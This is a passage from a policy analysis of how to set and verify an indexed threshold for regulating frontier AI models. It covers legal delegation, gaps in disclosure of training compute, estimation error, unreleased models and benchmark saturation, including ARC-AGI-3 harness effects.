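These aims can conflict, because compute is easier to know in advance, while test scores are easier for outsiders to check. An open-ended judgement by officials is hard to predict and hard for outsiders to check unless the officials publish their method and evidence.

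The objection is strongest for companies near the cutoff. The developer of the world's leading model can be fairly sure that any sensible authority will include it. A company whose models are a few months behind has more reason to worry, and may also have fewer lawyers to advise it.

An authority could remove much of the uncertainty by judging the state of the art first and applying the result later. Suppose it announced on 1 January that the threshold for training runs starting between April and September would be 8×10^25 FLOP. A developer starting in May would know its position as surely as under a fixed threshold. It would have less certainty when planning its data centres, and less still if the threshold were set in test scores.

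### Delay and lobbying

Advance notice also means that the evidence is already old when the line takes effect. Formal procedure adds more delay. The Commission changes the EU threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

American agencies are often slower. They usually have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. Review by a White House office typically adds several months for economically significant rules.

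Congress could shorten this process by limiting the comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule, and agencies can skip steps when they have good cause. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. But public comments also help catch mistakes and make officials answer for their decisions, and an authority that can change a legal threshold quickly needs both of these checks.

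Procedure explains only a small part of the delay in Brussels. About sixteen months passed between the July 2025 report of the Commission's plans and early December 2026. The Commission can revise the number without a new vote on the whole Act, and it had the legal power to do so throughout that period.

Politics probably had more to do with it. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. A change in the threshold can therefore both improve measurement and favour particular companies, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason decided it.

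A formula concentrates most lobbying in the period when legislators write the law. Lobbying can be effective then, as it was with SB 1047. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, California's legislators replaced its capability test, which had widened the bill's reach, with the $100 million cost condition, which could only narrow it. Periodic judgement gives companies and governments a new opportunity to press for such changes at every review. Requiring officials to publish the measured frontier separately from their decision about the threshold would help protect against this. If the largest run had tripled and the threshold had risen tenfold, everyone could see that the decision was based on something besides measurement.

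### How much a legislature can hand over

The EU's legislators gave the Commission express power to amend the compute threshold. EU law allows delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and a technical number that the Act makes adjustable fits easily within that limit. It is less clear whether the Commission could replace 10^25 FLOP with a formula, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would arguably amend the threshold, but it would also turn a fixed threshold into an indexed one, and a company that objected could challenge the change in the EU's courts.

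In the United States, the limits come from several Supreme Court doctrines. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The decision in *Loper Bright* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over small electric motors. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for them, and in 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition as reasonable. Today a court would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute, unless it found that Congress had authorised the department to define the term. A company that disagreed with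 an agency's definition of a "frontier" model could bring a similar case.

Congress can largely avoid this by expressly authorising an agency to define the term, but it must then decide how broad that power should be. If the agency may update only a compute threshold, it cannot switch to another measure when compute stops being a good one, which is the situation official judgement is supposed to handle. If it may define the frontier however it likes, opponents can argue that Congress has given away legislative power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935. The current test is easy to pass, but some justices want a stricter one. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, agencies also need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

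An indexed trigger could reduce this risk by dividing the work between Congress and officials. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions and may leave agencies to fill in the details. Congress could set the distance rule in the statute, deciding how close to the frontier a model must be before the law applies. It could also fix the kinds of evidence that count and the dates of review, and leave officials to determine the value of R(t). Officials would still have to use judgement, for example when compute and test scores pointed to different leaders, but they would be making a finding of fact that a court could check against a published record.

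## How much of the frontier outsiders can see

Whoever determines the reference point needs evidence about the leading models, and most of it belongs to the companies that built them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how much of it is public, using a sample of 62 models released up to August 2026. Of these, 35 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters, and 27 were closed. Every open-weight model had a public figure for its training compute, either from the developer or from an outside estimate. Nineteen of the closed models had none, including all those released in 2026. The sample is not a complete list, but the missing figures are a problem for an indexed trigger because most top-ranked models are closed.

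*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that OpenAI's documentation leaves out the number of parameters, the hardware and the training compute. Without those details, outsiders cannot use either of the two standard ways to count operations. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but it gave no figure for the largest.

Developers of open models often publish the figures needed to estimate training compute even when they don't publish the total. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

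This explains why Costa found a figure for every open-weight model while *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found very little disclosure of compute. Islam and Zaman audited the documentation for 41 open releases from 17 model families, and only two releases met their standard for stating the compute of the final training run. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget but not enough detail about the method. But 37 of the 41 stated the size of the training data, which is half of what the formula needs. When Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within a family, later releases lost credit on the compute indicators ten times and gained it six times, so a regulator can't assume that a developer who published a figure once will publish one again.

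The fullest declaration among these sources is for a very small model. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes its model as general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, reports about 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for pre-training, 21% average utilisation and a total of 5.7×10^22 FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1×10^14 operations per second, so anyone can check the figure:

235,000 × 3,600 × 3.1×10^14 × 0.21 ≈ 5.5×10^22 FLOP

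The later training stages plausibly account for the rest. The developer of a frontier model could publish the same four numbers on one line.

Few large companies disclose how much compute they use to train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training compute was among the topics on which companies revealed least. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three or fewer of the 34 points for disclosing what went into a model, such as data and compute, while IBM earned all 34. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may treat compute as a competitive advantage, but IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose this information.

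Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the fall in the average score partly reflects stricter scoring. Other evidence of a decline is more direct. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published a training compute figure of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave none in 2025. According to the index, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

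### How Epoch AI estimates the rest

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate a model's total training compute when the developer doesn't disclose it. Epoch AI prefers to calculate it from the model's size and training data, or failing that, from the hardware used. If it knows too little for either method, it estimates compute from benchmark scores.

The third method estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, for example,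 the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

For a study of Chinese AI, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4o and ten other models from their benchmark scores. Its estimate for GPT-4o was 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which Kumar and Manning used as the largest run of 2024. Epoch kept these estimates out of its database because they were more speculative than most of the other entries, so a reference point taken from the database in January 2025 would have left out GPT-4o.

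Using such estimates in a compute rule is also a logical problem, because a reference point based on benchmark scores makes it partly a test-score rule. The estimates also overstate the compute of efficient developers, since a model that does well for its size looks larger than it is. Epoch advises leaving them out of any study of how compute relates to scores, for much the same reason.

Epoch grades its confidence in each entry. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31. The grade applies to whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests.

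In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Nine of the estimates were high-precision, 14 were low-precision and 10 were speculative. Eight of the speculative entries gave no compute figure. Some of these eight were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch does not estimate compute from benchmark scores. Three were video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Only one figure, for Inflection-2 from 2023, is marked as directly reported. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch could not confidently rule them out. The number of models above the threshold was therefore 9, 23, 33 or as many as 55, depending on how much certainty is required. This may help explain why one count from Epoch's data gave about 30 models and another, a year later, gave about 18.

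Grok 3 held the record on that list, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Epoch could make a high-precision estimate because xAI and Elon Musk had talked publicly about the hardware and the training time. In July 2026 Epoch AI still named an xAI model, Grok 4, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26. If the outside guess of 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos is right, the true record was about twice as high.

### Two large revisions

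The 2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores. A year later, CSIS found it among the three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's data. The hardware evidence supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and the duration at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the two low figures give 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the two high figures give 5.7×10^26, so the 2025 estimate was too low by a factor of about two to nine.

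The estimate for Claude Opus 4 apparently moved the other way. Epoch's speculative estimate in 2025 was 1.5×10^26, but the model was not among the three that CSIS found above 10^26. Epoch had apparently lowered or withdrawn the figure, unless CSIS left out speculative entries. A law that relied on these estimates and set a threshold of 10^26 would have started covering GPT-4.5 and stopped covering Claude Opus 4, though neither model had changed.

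Even a "Confident" grade may be too coarse to rank the leading models by compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The grade allows for a threefold error, which is as large as the difference between those models. Outside estimates can distinguish Grok 4 from a model a hundredth of its size, but they can't show which of two similar runs is larger.

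### What a threefold error does to the line

In the invented example from the first section, A had the largest run at 5×10^26 FLOP, followed by B at 3×10^26, C at 10^26, D at 4×10^25 and E at 6×10^24. The law used a distance rule of one order of magnitude, so it covered A, B and C.

Suppose 5×10^26 is an outside estimate of A's compute and the real figure is three times that, 1.5×10^27. The correct line is then 1.5×10^26, which only A and B exceed, so the regulator has covered C by mistake. If the real figure is instead a third of the estimate, about 1.7×10^26, then B holds the record, the correct line is 3×10^25, and the rule should cover A, B, C and D.

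The same calculation for each of Epoch's grades, assuming that the other four figures are exact, gives these results.

| Grade of A's estimate | Correct coverage if A is at the bottom of its range | Correct coverage if A is at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| Likely (factor of 10) | A, B, C, D | A |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | B, C, D | A |

If the estimate is speculative, the regulator can't even be sure that the rule covers A. An error in the estimate can raise the line by any amount, but it can't lower the line below 3×10^25 because of B's run.

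Every estimate has some error, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three models used the same compute and each has an independent "Confident" estimate, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and a standard error of about 0.29 orders of magnitude. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, or about 0.25 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 1.8. The factor is 3.3 for "Likely" estimates and nearly 6 for "Speculative" ones. A regulator using outside estimates would therefore tend to set the line too high when several companies are close together. It could reduce this error by using the second-highest estimate or by giving less weight to uncertain ones.

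### Models that companies keep to themselves

Estimates start from publicly known models. A developer may also have unreleased models, which it has trained but not offered to the public, and secret runs, which it has not declared to the regulator. An unreleased model need not be secret. Anthropic's loss figures from December 2026, for example, included three unreleased models, the newest of which was clearly more capable than the company's best public model.

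Models that the public could not use also produced mathematical results in autumn 2026. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model (The Quantum Insider, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*). These results do not show how far ahead the internal models were, since a public model with a large enough computing budget might have found the same proofs. The term "unreleased" also needs a legal definition, because Physical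 Superintelligence was already using a non-public model as an outside company.

Safety problems can keep models off the market too. In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If such pauses become common, outsiders will usually be unable to test the best model in existence.

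A company could also hide a very large run fairly easily among its other work. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. The run would therefore have taken about a ninth of OpenAI's capacity, less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

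Estimates of a company's total computing capacity set an upper limit on the size of its training runs. If OpenAI had devoted all of its estimated 1.7 million chips to one run for three months at 40% utilisation, the run would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the largest known run. But OpenAI also has to serve its customers and run experiments, so the real limit is lower. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else.

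### The direction of the error

The example now includes a sixth invented model, F, which its developer trained with 2×10^27 FLOP and has not released. F would score 96 on the test, five points more than B. The table shows which models each rule selects when the regulator doesn't know about F and when it does.

| Rule | F hidden | F known |
|---|---|---|
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | A, B, C | A, B, F |
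| Within five points of the top score | A, B, C, D | B, F |
| Top three by score | B, C, D | B, C, F |

Because one run is hidden, the compute rule sets the line at 5×10^25 instead of 2×10^26. In general, if the largest known run is K and the largest actual run is H, the line is too low by a factor of H/K, and the rule wrongly covers every model between that line and the correct one. In this example, it wrongly covers model C. The score rule does worse, wrongly covering three models.

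When the most advanced model, F, is hidden from outsiders, the law covers less capable models it doesn't need to cover and misses F. The extra coverage costs money but does little to reduce safety. Missing F is much more serious, because F is the model the law most needs to cover.

F's developer can tell that the law applies without knowing the correct reference point, because its run is 40 times the published line and would still be well above the corrected one. If the law covers unreleased models, an honest developer will report F, and the regulator can then correct the line. The error lasts only if the law exempts unreleased models or the developer breaks the law.

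An inflated claim has the opposite effect. Suppose F does not exist and A's developer announces that A took 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the real figure. The line rises to 5×10^26, and B and C, which have the two best scores, are no longer covered. A stays covered, so its developer gains only publicity, unless the higher line also exempts smaller models it has. Because a false record exempts other companies' models, a regulator should demand stronger proof of a claim that would raise the line than of one that would lower it. It could keep the old reference point until it verified the new record.

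Understating compute helps the leader very little. To escape the rule, A's developer would have to declare less than 3×10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of B's compute and about a seventeenth of A's real compute. C's developer could escape by declaring slightly less than half of C's real compute, because the line is at 5×10^25 FLOP. The regulator therefore has most reason to check the models just above the line, in addition to the record holder.

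### Checking what developers declare

A developer can declare a false figure or fail to declare a run. Erben and colleagues reviewed ways to detect each. The table gives the legal position of each check under the EU's AI Act and, where there was one, its American counterpart.

| Check | Mainly detects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Two counting methods | false figures | The Commission can demand the underlying data, but the Act does not require two estimates |
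| Cloud-provider records | false figures | No clear authority under the Act |
| Identification of large cloud customers | undeclared runs | No clear authority under the Act; President Trump revoked the American order that required a basic version for foreign customers |
| Register of large clusters | undeclared runs | No such duty identified under the Act; the same revoked order required American reports |
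| Inference from performance | both | Regulators can use it as evidence, without a specific duty |
| Whistleblowers | both | Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive |

The first check has the firmest legal basis. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below the 10^25 FLOP line, to document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and to hand over the relevant information on request. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information.

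Comparing the two counts catches careless mistakes better than deliberate fraud. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. C's developer needs to be wrong by only slightly more than a factor of 2, far below that threshold. It could also make the two counts agree by understating both the number of chips and the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents cannot establish fraud with certainty, which would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

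Electricity use provides a third estimate. In Epoch AI's formula, an H100 chip draws 700 watts, the rest of the server raises that by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other losses add 8%, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs 1.4×10^18 operations in an hour, so C's run of 10^26 FLOP would use roughly 95 gigawatt-hours. If its developer declared just under half the compute, the run would have used about twice as much electricity as the declaration implied. But the developer could explain the difference by claiming 20% utilisation, which is low but not impossible. The regulator would need performance logs from the run to disprove that claim.

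#### Cloud records and large customers

A cloud provider records its customers' use for billing and to monitor its machines. These records can show whether a customer had tens of thousands of closely connected chips for several months, which suggests a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their likely utilisation and the time gives an upper limit on the run's size.

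Checking a developer's declaration against its cloud provider's records would work best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips, so for their laboratories the records and the declaration would come from the same company. A developer that rents hardware could also split a run between several providers, each of which would see only part of it.

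About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments, especially the American one, or would have to apply its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for records as proof of its own declaration. An honest company near the line might welcome this, but a dishonest one would not request the records.

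Rules could also require providers to identify any customer who rents more than a set amount of compute, much as money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers. The regulator would then have a list of companies to question, but it wouldn't know from the list what they had trained.

#### Registers of large clusters

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips reach that peak, and at 40% utilisation they could perform 3×10^26 FLOP in three months. A cluster a third of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in the same time and stay below the reporting threshold. A register for an indexed trigger would need a lower threshold that accounts for longer runs and for several sites working together.

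Governments can also find unreported clusters using power data, chip makers' sales records and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government with intelligence services can probably make better estimates than a nonprofit like Epoch AI.

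But a register shows where someone could train a frontier model, not whether they did. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the rest presumably does ordinary work. A register is most useful for spotting a newcomer with enough chips to reach the frontier, and much less useful for working out what an established company has done with a million chips.

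#### Performance and insiders

Regulators could use the benchmark method to look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Since the average error is a factor of 2.2, the method would not catch C's developer. It would also cast suspicion on honest developers with better training techniques. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the techniques behind reasoning models could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. A regulator comparing these models with older ones might have accused every company that used the techniques of hiding 90% of its compute. The method also can't find a secret model that nobody outside the company has tested.

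Whistleblowers are the most promising way to find deliberate concealment, because an employee may know about both a secret training run and a false declaration. A run with tens of thousands of chips involves many people, including some at the cloud provider or data centre. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation when they report breaches, and keeps their identities confidential. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in California, where much of the relevant work takes place.

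Erben and colleagues also describe a stronger check for the future, in which chips log their own activity for inspectors to examine. This could in principle detect both false and missing declarations. In 2025 the technology was not ready, and it would need cooperation from chip makers, cloud providers, developers and governments worldwide.

For now, the Commission can compel a provider to explain its figures but has few independent ways to check them. This is tolerable for R(t), because a small lie would not exempt the leader from the rule and a large one is risky. The weakness matters more for models near the threshold.

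### Whether unreleased models should count

F raises two separate questions: whether the law should cover it, and whether it should set the reference point for other models.

The case for covering F is strong. A company can use a model internally for research or to write software long before selling it, and thieves can steal an unreleased model. If the law ignored unreleased models, a developer could also avoid its duties by giving access only to selected partners. The duty would have to start at a definite point, such as the end of the main training run, because companies keep modifying models and may never declare an internal one finished.

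Letting F set the reference point is more doubtful. R(t) would then measure the frontier accurately, and the law would stop covering C, as an indexed trigger intends. But C is just as capable as before, and the public can't use F. A company that trained a huge model and kept it private would reduce the duties on models that millions of people use. A company with several products just above the threshold might do this on purpose.

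Using only released models for the reference point avoids this, and outsiders can at least test them. But it sets the line lower than the true frontier would, so the law covers more trailing models. In the example, the compute rule would cover A, B, C and F. That seems acceptable when the gap between internal and public models is a few months. If companies held their best models back for years, the law would gradually cover more ordinary models, and the regulator would have to include unreleased models or shorten the distance.

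A legislature could also count an unreleased model after a delay, such as six months after training ended. F would then raise the line even if its developer never sold it, but no developer could use a newly finished model to exempt its other products immediately. Whatever it chooses, the legislature should require developers to report unreleased models, because the regulator cannot otherwise know how large the gap is.

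### Whether a secret figure can bind companies

Even if a rule excludes unreleased models, a compute-based reference point R(t) would usually depend on confidential declarations, because most leading closed models on sale have no published compute figure. Test scores for released models avoid this problem, since anyone with access can run the tests.

A company can't obey a line that it doesn't know, so the regulator would have to disclose the line. The simplest way, publishing the line and keeping the reference point secret, wouldn't work because the distance rule is in the statute and anyone could use it to calculate the reference point. If the regulator publishes a line of 2×10^26 and the distance is one order of magnitude, the largest run must be 2×10^27. If the largest publicly known run is 5×10^26, everyone learns that somebody has done a run four times as large. Few companies can do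 one that size, so competitors could probably guess whose it is.

Rounding would hide some of this. If the regulator always rounded the line down to half-order steps, such as 10^26 and 3.2×10^26, F would put the line at 10^26, which would reveal only that the largest run is between 10^27 and 3.2×10^27. C would be covered although it is below the exact line. This is a modest drawback, because the reference point is uncertain anyway and an exact line would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

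Another approach is to keep the line secret too and tell each developer privately whether a planned run would cross it. Developers could abuse this by asking about several imaginary runs. If a company knows that the line is between 10^25 and 10^27, each answer lets it halve the range on a logarithmic scale, and after five answers it knows the line to within about 15%. The regulator would have to limit each company to one question per real project. Private answers would also make it hard for anyone else to check that the regulator treated competitors equally.

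A published, rounded line is the better choice. Companies could plan around it, especially if the regulator announced it some months ahead. The declarations behind it could stay confidential with the body that certifies the result. A developer that objected to the line would still struggle to dispute evidence it was not allowed to see. An independent reviewer with access to the figures could check the calculation on its behalf, and the regulator could publish the evidence after a year or two, when it would have less commercial value.

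## Whether tests still tell the leading models apart

Even if outsiders can test every leading model, they can use the scores to locate the frontier only if the scores differ. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is usually 100%.

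The three most capable models in their table from early 2025 were OpenAI's o3-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini.

| Benchmark | Range of the three models' scores | Judgement of Hobbhahn and colleagues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.9–81.3% | possibly almost saturated, but mainly with elaborate prompting |
| GPQA-diamond | 59.6–71.7% | clearly not saturated |
| MATH-level-5 | 73.0–95.2% | apparently not saturated |
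| HumanEval | 93.9–97.0% | plausibly saturated by May |

None of the four benchmarks met the definition on these scores, and HumanEval's third score was six points below the maximum. A benchmark can stop being useful well before it meets the definition.

The full basket also includes parts of two engineering benchmarks, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench. To save money, the regulator would use only 50 of the 500 SWE-Bench tasks. Each task would then be worth two points, so a model would be within one point of the ceiling only if it solved all 50.

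Results on harder tests suggest that most of this basket is now out of date. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. MATH-level-5 consists of easier problems from school competitions, so it almost certainly no longer separates the leading models. The same is probably true of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and HumanEval. The two engineering benchmarks are less certain to be out of date, because a long task gives a model more chances to fail.

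Epoch AI's formula, from the earlier section on test scores, shows how differences between models' scores disappear near a test's ceiling. The table applies the formula to three capability scores that Epoch gave leading models in autumn 2026. It covers two tests, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI, and ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

| Model's capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
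|---|---|---|
| 166 | 98.7% | 84% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

The first and last models are about five months of progress apart. Their scores differ by one percentage point on ARC-AGI but by seven on WeirdML.

### What a ceiling does to the legal line

A model with perfect scores on all four benchmarks in the worked example would get a combined score of

2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90

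If three models were within one point of the maximum on every benchmark, their combined scores would all fall between 4.80 and 4.90. Each correct answer on GPQA-diamond adds about 0.017 to the combined score, so a difference of six questions would span the whole range. A regulator could still set a threshold at 4.85, but which models scored above it would depend largely on luck.

With a wider distance, the problem is instead that the indexed trigger can become a fixed threshold without anyone amending the statute. Under the earlier example of a rule that covers every model within 2.1 units of the leader, the line can never rise above 2.80, because the leader can never score more than 4.90. The law would therefore keep covering o3-mini, which scored 3.11, and every later model at least as good, however far the frontier moved.

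### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A benchmark can reach this point within months. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The model receives a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that median.

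When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

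The two highest scores came from an adapted test set-up, in which the software, memory and settings around the model were arranged differently. ARC Prize also tests models in a standard set-up, which is the same for every developer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest results for three of the models below.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |
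| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, but in the adapted one it could at best tie with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind the leader in the standard set-up and 2.5 points behind in the adapted one. If a law covered every model within five points of the top score, the cutoff would be 76.2% on the standard results, and the law would cover only Fable 5.2. On the adapted results, the cutoff would be 95%, and the law would cover the other three models.

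OpenAI had identified the reason for the gap in July. In the official set-up, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. The model also produced about a sixth as much text.

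Scores also depend on how much effort the tester allows. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting and 17.5% at "low". With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, so more effort does not always help. In the adapted set-up, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The model's published scores on this one benchmark therefore range from 17.5% to 99.9%.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as saturating ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark does not meet the stricter definition of saturation, which requires three models within a point of the ceiling. In the adapted set-up, the third-best model is 2.5 points short of the ceiling. In the standard set-up, the benchmark still separates the leading models very well.

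A regulator could also recover some of the lost information by comparing models' action counts directly. In the adapted set-up at its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The score gives no extra credit for this, so a later model that needed half as many actions as Astra would score almost the same.

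### Which set-up a law should use

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% score. But the standard score also depends on a harness (the software around a model), and that harness makes it harder for the model to use its earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize, the standard set-up compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

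Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator specify a common set-up in detail. For question-and-answer tests, the model would reason step by step without worked examples, and testers would average three runs on most of the benchmarks. For engineering tasks, the model would get a few basic tools. They do not ask for the best possible software, because in their view a regulator needs to know only the relative differences between models.

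The ARC-AGI-3 results undermine that reasoning. The adapted set-up added 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, 37 to GPT-6 Astra's and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. The higher scorers had less room to gain, but a common set-up still doesn't lower all models' scores equally.

Using the best score anyone has achieved would come closer to measuring what a model can do, which is what lawmakers care about, but it would also let outsiders move the line. In July, when the best verified score was 7.78%, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public puzzles with models already on sale. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so it is unclear which model a law should credit with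 the 99%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness.

A developer can't predict how well its model will perform in someone else's software a few months after release. A workable compromise would be to test each model both in a common set-up and in the one its developer recommends to customers, and to cover any model that is close enough to the leader in either. With a five-point margin, that would cover all four models in the table. Results from third-party software could lead the regulator to retest a model, but they wouldn't automatically change the line.

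The tests that still separate leading models are also expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if testing a model on it costs more than about $1,000. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but it would be a significant expense for an agency testing dozens of models at several settings. A regulator could use fewer puzzles, but then chance would affect the result more.

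### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Some benchmark questions have wrong official answers. The 43% error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers was an extreme case, but Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that GPQA-diamond also has wrong or unanswerable questions. Suppose 10 of its 198 answers are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%. Three such models would tie at the true maximum, but the benchmark would not count as saturated because their scores would be five points below 100%.

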